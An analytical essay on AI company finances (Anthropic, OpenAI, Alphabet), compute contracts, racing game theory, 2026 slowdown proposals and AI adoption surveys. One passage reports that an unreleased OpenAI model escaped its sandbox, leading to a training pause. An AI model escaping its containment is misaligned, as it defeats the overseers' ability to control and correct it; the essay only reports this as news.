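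But Patel's believer would fund more training from the $50 billion profit, not by taking compute away from customers. Training spending would double from $50 billion to $100 billion, two thirds of a $150 billion compute budget, and the company would break even.

Whether the extra doubling is worth $50 billion depends on the value of the added capability, which the logarithm doesn't determine. If each doubling of compute also doubled what customers would pay, the value of training would rise in proportion to spending, without diminishing returns. Patel made a similar point when he said that the returns on a genius could still be quite high. Nobody knows how the value of AI changes as it approaches Amodei's threshold.

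Anthropic has acted more like Patel's believer than like Amodei's model. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of that was for its own use. If so, at most $3 billion went on serving customers, who paid $16.3 billion, more than $5 for each dollar of compute used to serve them. Anthropic could have made a large profit on that margin, but it spent the difference on research, staff and other costs, and made an operating loss of $693 million. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's strategy is to keep reinvesting revenue in research, talent and computing infrastructure.

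Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It returned to a loss in the third, partly because of expensive short-term compute and partly, as Rijo notes, because of a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Patel's objection is valid for a company that plans to keep large profits, but Anthropic has not yet kept large profits.

### Which products pay for compute in time?

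The need to pay for compute before AGI justifies a product only if the product earns back its own cost soon enough. A simple test is its payback period, the time an investment takes to return its cost.

Suppose a product costs $1 billion to build and earns $50 million a month after running costs. It repays its cost in 20 months. If the company expects AGI in three years, the product will have earned $1.8 billion by then, leaving $800 million for compute. At the price per gigawatt that Amodei gave Patel, that would pay for 53 to 80 megawatts for a year.

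A product with the same cost but a seven-year payback period earns about $12 million a month. After three years it has returned $429 million, leaving the company with $571 million less for compute than if it hadn't built the product. Someone who expects AGI by then can't defend the product as a way to pay for training.

The first case has less slack than the 36 months suggest. Anthropic typically buys compute 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*, so capacity due by the third year has to be ordered in the second. The company could order before the product had repaid its cost, but it would then be relying on a sales forecast.

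Earnings may also shrink. A broker quoted in Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026) says price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter. If the product's earnings started at $50 million a month and fell by 3% a month, they would take 30 months to repay $1 billion. If they fell by 5% a month, they would never fully repay it.

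A product that is slow to repay its cost can still be worth building if it attracts investment now. Suppose the seven-year product has sales of $600 million a year, nearly all of which is spent on running it. If investors value the company at seven times its sales, the product adds $4.2 billion to the company's valuation. The company can then sell $1 billion of new shares and recover the cost almost at once, long before the product itself has repaid it.

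This works only if investors expect the sales to last. A leader who privately expects AGI to wipe out those sales in three years is selling shares at a price based on income he doesn't expect. He may think the buyers will do well anyway because AGI will make the company worth far more, but that is the promise Altman made to investors in 2019, and this leader's investors are entitled to hear it too.

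#### Advertising, subscriptions and coding tools

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort". By August, advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. OpenAI hasn't said how much the advertising system cost to build. If it cost $1 billion and half of the revenue remains after expenses, the system would earn back its cost in 24 months, which fits within a three-year timeline.

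Advertising has made little difference to OpenAI's finances so far. The company's operating loss in the third quarter was about $3.6 billion a month, more than 40 times its advertising revenue in August. Advertising may have room to grow, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. That leaves more than a billion people who use OpenAI's compute without paying and were bringing in about $1 each per year from adverts.

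Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) reports that two months before the launch, OpenAI paused its work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT, which was losing ground to Google's Gemini. This suggests that OpenAI put the quality of its models first when it had to choose, although a company that cared only about advertising revenue might have done the same, because adverts are worth little without users.

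Subscriptions pass the test more easily. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have trained most of the models behind it even without selling subscriptions. The main extra cost is the compute to serve subscribers, which they pay for monthly. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company's sales to businesses also doubled in the third quarter and now bring in more than half of its revenue.

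Coding tools have been the most successful of the three. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) names Claude Code as a particular driver of Anthropic's growth. According to Periodista Digital, the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October. That adds roughly $830 million to monthly sales. At that rate, a model that cost $10 billion to train could repay its cost within a year or two from only a modest part of Anthropic's sales.

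Coding tools also help to build the next model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", with AI increasingly doing the work of improving AI. A company with that plan would want a good coding model even if nobody bought it, so Claude Code isn't evidence that Amodei doubts his timeline.

Products for slow-moving industries would find this test harder to pass. The Tribune reports that Anthropic intends to explore uses of Claude in robotics and healthcare. Anthropic hasn't published what these projects will cost or when it expects them to repay the investment, but if they take seven years, they will need a justification other than paying for compute.

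### Does Anthropic still need the money?

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.7 billion. Some reports give the figure as $112 billion because they leave out the short-term investments, while others include them and give $131 billion or $132 billion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* says that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so its holdings equaled 93% of all the money it had raised from investors.

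Anthropic's ordinary business had also stopped using up cash. As Mowshowitz points out, its operating cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after being negative in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A company can have positive operating cash flow and still report an operating loss, because some of the costs in its accounts don't use cash in the same period. Anthropic also earned more than $1 billion in interest in those six months, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

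Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, before fees. Adding these amounts to the June figure gives about $249 billion, ignoring what it earned or spent in between.

Without any customers, $249 billion would cover Anthropic's existing compute contracts until about April 2029. This counts the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 and assumes the other payments due by the end of 2030 are spread evenly. With salaries and other costs, the money would run out several months sooner. Amodei has a hunch that there is a 50% chance of powerful AI by about the same time. On his timeline, Anthropic could come close to paying for its existing contracts until AGI without selling anything more.

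The first step of the funding argument has also weakened for Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were up 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The gap is partly due to timing, because the costs appear in the accounts only when capacity becomes available, and Anthropic had ordered a great deal that hadn't arrived. In the third quarter, compute rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Still, sales at October's rate of $81 billion a year would cover the payments due in the year to September 2027 and leave about $10 billion towards salaries and everything else.

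But Anthropic couldn't have raised this money without its customers. Its investors bought shares in a company with revenue of $17.0 billion in one quarter, and they wouldn't have paid nearly as much for a laboratory with no sales. The need to raise money is therefore a very good explanation of why Anthropic built Claude Code, but a weaker explanation of why it would launch another small product today.

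Future revenue still matters for contracts that come due later. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic owes an average of about $117 billion a year. If compute stays at 58% of revenue, Anthropic needs sales of about $200 billion a year, roughly two and a half times October's rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) similarly concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppliers and lenders will want evidence that revenue can grow that much before signing another contract, and the best evidence is growth in Anthropic's current sales.

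For the next year or so, the supply of compute may limit Anthropic more than money does. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), that it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources". It is also willing to pay extra for short-term capacity, as one would expect of a company that has money but can't get enough chips. More cash would help Anthropic outbid others for existing chips, but it wouldn't quickly increase the total supply.

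The funding reply applies even less well to Alphabet. Alphabet had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, and it can pay for Google DeepMind's research with search advertising revenue. If it builds an AI product that will take many years to earn back its cost, a shortage of money for training is a poor explanation for that decision.

### OpenAI's larger gap

OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Its revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. It lost about $1.09 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. 金融界 notes that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, and that an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent.

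Anthropic lost only $567 million on $17.0 billion of revenue in the same quarter. The gap in sales is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The difference in losses is too large for these accounting methods to explain.

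Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. The forecast shortfall of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030 averages about $56 billion a year, so a $20 billion round would cover a little over four months.

If investors kept valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, it could raise $278 billion by selling new shares amounting to about 18% of the enlarged company, which would be expensive but possible. If slow sales cut the valuation to $500 billion, raising the same sum would require about 36%, and the gap itself would be larger because of the lost revenue. OpenAI therefore has good reason to want more revenue, even from a business as small as its advertising. Altman would need the money whether he expected AGI in 2028 or in 2050, so the adverts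 are very weak evidence of which date he believes.

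## Do competitors force the spending whatever a company believes?

Competition might explain Alphabet's AI spending. If OpenAI or Anthropic reached AGI while Alphabet waited, Alphabet could lose much of its existing business as well as the chance of a new one. A chief executive who thinks AGI unlikely this decade might therefore build the same data centres as one who expects it in 2028.

### A game with two companies

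Suppose that two companies must each decide whether to build a large data centre or hold back. Building costs 100. AGI arrives in time for the data centre to matter with probability *p*, and it is then worth 1,000 to a company that has built alone, or 500 each if both have built. A company that held back while its rival built loses 300 if AGI arrives, because the rival takes its customers. If neither builds, neither gains or loses anything. On average, each company can expect:

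| | Rival builds | Rival holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Build** | 500*p* − 100 | 1,000*p* − 100 |
| **Hold** | −300*p* | 0 |

If the rival builds, building is better when 500*p* − 100 > −300*p*, or when *p* is above 12.5%. If the rival holds, building is better when *p* is above 10%. So a company that puts *p* above 12.5% should build whatever it expects its rival to do.

When *p* is 15%, two companies that both build lose 25 each on average, whereas they would lose nothing if both held back. Holding back together is better for both as long as *p* is below 20%. But each would do better still by building while the other holds back, so they both build (economists call this a prisoner's dilemma). They also both build when *p* is 90%, and they gain 350 each. Someone who sees only the two data centres can't tell whether *p* is 15% or 90%, only that it is above a low threshold.

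The threshold depends on how much building costs compared with what is at stake. If building cost 400 instead of 100, a company facing a rival that builds would need *p* above 50%, and its data centre would be much better evidence that it believed in a short timeline. Nobody knows the real stakes, but Alphabet expects capital expenditure of about $200 billion in 2026. If two companies were competing for a prize of $10 trillion, and being left behind cost $3 trillion, spending $200 billion would make sense at any *p* above 2.5%.

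Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, describes an extreme version of this reasoning. He asked current and former OpenAI staff about the company's high costs and growing competition, and they replied that none of it mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith calls this Pascal's Wager, after the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. If the prize is large enough, almost any probability of winning it justifies almost any budget, so an observer can't infer the probability from the budget. Smith doubts that OpenAI's big investors are counting on such a prize, because he sees no sign that a godlike AI will appear overnight and leave everyone else with nothing.

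Adding competitors makes the problem worse. With five companies sharing the prize, each would get only 200 if all of them built. The threshold for building regardless of what the others do rises to 20%, but all five would be better off if none of them built until *p* reached 50%. Every company therefore spends money that all of them would prefer to save across a much wider range of beliefs.

Companies also don't have to be competing for AGI. Google put more AI into its search engine to stay relevant as chatbots became popular, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). A company that put the chance of AGI near zero could still build data centres for fear of losing customers to a better chatbot.

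### Why not wait and see?

In the game, both companies choose at the same time. A real company could wait to see what its rival builds, and economists have long studied why companies often invest early instead. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1983 article on capital as a commitment is about investing to deter rivals, which can work because the company can't easily undo the investment.

Suppose a data centre costs 100, and the market is worth 150 to one company or 80 each to two. Once the first company has built, a second would spend 100 to earn 80, so it stays out. But if the first company could sell its data centre for the full 100, it would rather sell than share the market and earn 80. The second company could then build, expecting the first to leave. So building first keeps the rival out only because the first company can't get its money back.

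A non-cancellable lease could also deter rivals, which gives a company in a race some reason to sign one. But deterrence doesn't seem to have worked among the largest AI companies. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and it plans another significant increase in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026).

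In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which companies watch and respond to each other's progress. In models of this kind, a company that falls far behind may give up because catching up would cost more than its chance of winning is worth. When the race is close, both companies have a strong reason to keep spending. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei says US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the pressure to keep up should be near its strongest.

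### What executives say about investing too little

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, and that Google could use any spare infrastructure elsewhere in its business. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw a greater risk in preparing for superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) in five years if it was possible in three.

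Alphabet's executives were still defending early investment in October 2026. The company's president, Ruth Porat, said at a conference on 12 October, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). On 28 October, Pichai called Alphabet's spending "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise".

Zuckerberg's remark matches the game most closely, because he compares the harm of building too early with the harm of building too late. That comparison can favour building even if he doesn't think a three-year timeline is likely. Pichai's and Porat's remarks would suit almost any company with growing demand. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the third quarter to $30.7 billion and its operating income tripled, so some of the spending already serves paying customers. An executive would also make remarks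 like these to defend a large budget, whatever the real reason for it.

Google and SpaceXAI both rent compute to Anthropic, although they train models that compete with Claude. This fits badly with the idea that companies are desperate not to fall behind, because a company that expected the winner to take everything would be unlikely to rent scarce chips to a rival. Google's stake in Anthropic may partly explain its choice, since Google would share in the gains if Anthropic won.

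### Defensive spending can still lose money

One objection is that a bad investment doesn't benefit shareholders just because a competitor is making it too. In the game at 15%, if its rival builds, a company loses 25 on average by building and 45 by holding, so building is the right decision even though it loses money. An investor who owned equal shares of both companies would prefer that neither built.

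Investors have begun to worry about this spending. After Alphabet's results on 28 October, its shares fell by a record amount, cutting its market value by nearly $500 billion. It had spent $9.1 billion more in the quarter than its businesses generated in cash, and had sold bonds and shares to raise money. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that Meta planned to raise nearly $100 billion, mostly for AI, and that Amazon's free cash flow was also negative.

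The fall in Alphabet's shares isn't a good measure of how much value its AI spending destroyed, because the same results included weak advertising growth and an $8.7 billion loss on its investments, mainly its stake in SpaceX. We also can't infer from the share price what would have happened to Alphabet if it had stopped building while OpenAI and Anthropic continued.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, point out that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much investment, as the internet did in the late 1990s. They think that AI spending has outrun revenue in some parts of the industry but not others. A race could cause such overinvestment if each company responds sensibly to the others but together they build more than customers will pay for. Overinvestment is therefore a good reason not to buy the shares, but it doesn't show that the companies misjudged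 their own interests or disbelieve their timelines.

### What a race doesn't explain

The race to build AGI gives a company a reason to match its rivals' compute, but not to spend on projects that don't affect who wins. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes the driverless-taxi company Waymo, lost $2.0 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Waymo has competitors of its own, but closing it would bring OpenAI and Anthropic no closer to AGI. If Alphabet's leaders expect AGI in two or three years, they need a reason other than the race to keep funding Waymo.

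Competition also explains how much compute a company buys better than it explains how long the company commits to pay for it. If a rival opens a data centre in 2027, the company has a reason to have capacity in 2027, but that alone doesn't justify an agreement that runs until 2045. The demands of suppliers and their lenders better explain the agreement's length.

The race explanation is least useful for a company that chooses to buy less than its rivals. In early 2026 Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10 gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, while OpenAI had announced deals for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025 alone. The figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026), which notes that much about OpenAI's deals was unclear. Amodei said that Anthropic's purchases were comparable to those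 of the biggest players, but also that some competitors were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool" and that buying too much could bankrupt Anthropic.

So competition didn't force Anthropic to match the largest spending plans, and Anthropic didn't lose its market position by spending less. By the third quarter its reported revenue was well above OpenAI's, though the two companies count sales differently. But it later paid heavily for short-term compute and signed far larger contracts, which suggests it had bought less than it turned out to need.

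Pressure from rivals is a reason to buy more compute, so citing the race makes it harder to answer Patel's complaint that Anthropic buys too little.

### Would the companies slow down together?

If companies are spending mainly because their rivals are, they should be willing to slow down together but reluctant to do it alone. In 2026, leaders and staff at the AI companies made several proposals to slow down together, so their statements can be compared with their actions.

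In the simple game, both companies gain 350 by building at a *p* of 90%, so neither would want a joint slowdown. Suppose, however, that AGI is dangerous, and each company also loses 450 if it arrives, whoever built it. If both build, each gets 50*p* − 100, which is a loss at any probability. At 90%, each loses 55 on average, but a company that held back while its rival built would lose 675, and one that built while its rival held back would gain 395. A leader with a short timeline could therefore sincerely ask everyone to stop, yet keep building until they did.

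A leader at 15% in the original game would also welcome a joint slowdown, simply to save money. The 2026 proposals would mostly restrict training and releases, and companies could still buy as many chips as they liked, so the proposals don't look like an attempt to save money.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model the choice between racing and slowing down in more detail. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from zero to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each step forward raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

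If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Both firms race when the effective hazard, a measure of the disaster risk over the whole race, is lower than this. A firm that slows alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Universal racing breaks down only when the hazard is above this higher figure. Between the two figures, the firms may either both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.

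In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, if two firms start level, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each and racing is worth 0.345, in units of a firm's initial profit, so both would be about 16% better off pacing. But if a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, it gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had kept racing.

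Pacing can last in this middle range without a law, because a firm that cheats can expect its rival to start racing again. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a model, since a cheat can then build a lead before anyone responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, is about firms that can't restart once they stop. It found that poor monitoring can lead to a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

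The model has only two firms, and they care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Real AI companies have more rivals, including some in China, which should make cooperation harder, but cooperation should be easier if their leaders also care about harm to everyone else.

#### What they asked for

The first proposal is *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of several companies signed in July 2026. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

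By 11 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a slowdown with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei published his first appeal the next day. He promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others did, but said common limits on the pace of progress needed coordination across the industry. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

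*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) observed that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition between them made their proposals depend on collaboration. This is what the race explanation predicts. However, a company gives up very little by asking its rivals to slow down, and it could profit from doing so. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

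#### What they did

The companies' actions fit the prediction less well. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI said this had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

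On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, six weeks would use up half of that lead. But smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

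Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and the company kept releasing products. That is a good reason not to treat six weeks as a measured sacrifice. It is harder to believe that Anthropic invented the delay, since its October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but funds that track a major share index had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

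Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). So Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too, but it calls its own rule an experiment and might have started with a short period for that reason.

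Google looks more like a company pushed by competition. Its leaders supported the calls for a slower pace, but the company launched Gemini 4 at the end of September. It has released AI products faster since July, when a delay to a flagship model led people to ask whether it was falling behind.

By early December the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, with no new law and no real enforcement. This is weak evidence that they were unwilling to slow down together, because competitors who agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) already advised on reducing that risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators make pacing easier to sustain because they let rivals see progress sooner, so Anthropic's unilateral decision to admit them could help a later agreement.

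The pauses show that competitive pressure leaves companies some freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped important work for a few weeks when they thought the danger was high enough, and both continued to compete afterward. Neither pause is strong evidence about AGI timelines, because even someone who expects AGI in 2050 would have good reason to stop training if an existing model escaped.

Anthropic also kept adding compute after calling for a slower pace. Blackstone's $63 billion chip-leasing plan came about six weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

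## Can slow adoption explain long-term plans?

Amodei's main explanation for Anthropic's caution is that customers will take time to adopt AI. He told Patel that he limits compute purchases despite his short timeline because AI will spread through the economy at a pace that is "fast, but not infinitely fast". The diffusion lag is the time between an AI capability existing and the economy paying for it at scale. If the lag is long, a company could build AGI in 2028 and still need salespeople and ordinary customers well into the 2030s.

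A company's budget depends on three dates: when AGI exists, when customers use it widely, and when it brings in revenue. Critics usually treat these as a single date. Wide use can come long before revenue, as it has for ChatGPT, where more than 90% of users pay nothing. Revenue can also come first, if a few industries pay enormous sums while everyone else hesitates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) raises this possibility for software engineering, where heavy use might be enough to justify the investment in AI.

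### One or two years, or decades

Amodei told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the "country of geniuses" after one or two years. He could imagine it taking five, though he was sceptical. His hunch was that the capability itself would arrive in one to three years. Counting from February 2026, the revenue would then arrive between early 2028 and early 2031, or as late as early 2034 with the five-year lag.

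Later in the same conversation, he said it was hard to see how trillions in revenue wouldn't arrive before 2030. That is tighter than his own range, because a five-year lag would meet that deadline only if the capability had existed by the end of 2024.

The delays Amodei described are mostly organisational. A developer working alone can start using Claude Code in minutes. At a large company, lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to set it up for everyone. Executives must then justify spending perhaps $50 million and explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will use it. He said that start-ups adopt such a product many months before a large company that sells food.

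Medicine would be slower. Even if an AI invented a cure, companies would have to manufacture it and regulators approve it. Amodei pointed out that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and polio still survives in remote places after 50 years of vaccination. He expects adopting AI in most of the economy to be easier than eradicating polio. He would add another year or two for robots.

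Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer lag, as they explain in a 2025 essay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will take decades. *Lab vs. Life* summarises the four stages in their account: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and norms change to support that use.

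Each stage has its own maximum speed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made those parts efficient. Regulation and other outside constraints slow the rest. In law, they add, competitors can use AI against each other without anyone else benefiting.

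How long the lag lasts depends on whether better AI shortens it, which is disputed. Amodei thinks it does, up to a point. He said big companies bought Claude Code much faster than they had bought ordinary access to Anthropic's models, because it was a more compelling product. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the barriers lie outside the AI system, so even an AI that improved itself couldn't remove them by becoming more capable. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

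The first few years of adoption can't settle whether AI will keep spreading slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI isn't continuous with past technologies. Slow adoption of a system that needs constant supervision is only modest evidence about how quickly a system that doesn't need it would spread.

The two sides disagree about whether anyone would notice AGI. Amodei said that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses" existed. Narayanan and Kapoor think people might not recognize AGI even after it had been built, partly because the idea is so imprecise. If they are right, a company could hardly plan around the date of its arrival.

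### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Patel disagreed, saying that "diffusion is cope". He argued that when a model can't do something, people blame the customer for slow adoption. Yet firms hire people all the time, even though that is harder than installing an AI ought to be. A new employee takes months to learn the job, whereas an AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and copies of it can share what they learn. An employer also takes a chance on each new person, but could deploy a thousand copies of a model it had already tested.

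If employers still prefer people despite all this, the most likely reason is that the AI can't do the whole job. Patel gave the example of his own business, where he had spent years trying to use language models for text-only tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. Lawyers and procurement departments hadn't delayed him, but the models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and, unlike his employees, didn't improve with feedback.

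Amodei agreed that AGI hadn't arrived, but said that adoption takes time for reasons unrelated to the models' limits. Claude Code is evidence for this because a start-up and a bank can buy the same product on the same day. If the start-up uses it months earlier, a missing capability can't explain the gap.

The comparison with hiring is also incomplete because companies already have standard contracts for human employees and rules about what they may see, and courts know who is liable when they make a mistake. Firms will have to develop much of this for AI workers, however quickly an AI can read the files. But they would need to do it only once for each kind of work, so it better explains a delay of a year or two than one of several decades.

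Patel also argued that AI could do without slow customers. If the bank JPMorgan or the drug maker Moderna didn't want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies. He allowed a year for clinical trials, noting that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, which better science might change. The AI laboratory could also have the geniuses work on AI research, where it needs nobody's permission.

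Amodei agreed that trials would go faster, then turned to whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion. He didn't explain why AI-run companies would be slow. One partial explanation is that a drug company run by AIs would still need factories and regulatory approval, and hospitals would check its products as carefully as anyone else's. But an AI-run software company or trading fund would face far fewer obstacles, and it wouldn't have to persuade any managers to reorganise. This is a serious objection to the idea that adoption will lag by decades. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's lag of one or two years, since a new company needs about that long to build anything physical.

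Slow sales alone don't show whether adoption is slow or the capability is missing. Amodei expects the capability early, with a moderate lag before adoption, while Patel expects it later, with a short lag. Both could predict the same revenue in 2030.

### What adoption surveys measure

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of American firms' use of AI. The sample is 1.2 million businesses, and about 20,000 of them answered each two-week round at the end of 2025. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to use in any business function.

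That change makes the long-run trend easy to misread. Allen reports that under the old question, adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6% of firms. Measured adoption was about 18% at the end of 2025, but much of that jump came from the new wording.

AI use has grown slowly under the new wording. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from December to May, and was 19.8% on 3 May. It rose among firms with at least 20 employees but hardly changed among smaller ones. If the overall share kept rising by about 0.4 percentage points a month, half of firms would be using AI by the middle of 2032. New technologies usually spread faster in the middle of their adoption than at the beginning, so firms will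 probably reach that level sooner.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. The table uses Allen's comparison and adds an employment-weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

| What the survey counts | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that used AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
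| The same, giving large employers more weight | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it at work every day in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Share of the labour force at firms whose executives report using AI | November 2025 | 78% |

A firm with 10,000 employees counts once in the first row and 10,000 times in the last, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. The last row can also overstate how widely workers use AI, because a company counts as a user even if most of its staff never use it.

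Amodei said that start-ups adopt AI before large companies. Census figures show that large firms are more likely than tiny ones to use AI, but both claims can be true if large companies start using it somewhere early and take a long time to adopt it throughout. In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The gap persisted in August, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. A large firm can answer yes to the survey if only one of its many departments uses AI, and most tiny firms are nothing like the technology start-ups Amodei had in mind.

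Answers to the Census Bureau's extra questions support this. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the survey covered. Most said it helped with existing tasks, and only 2% reported reducing employment.

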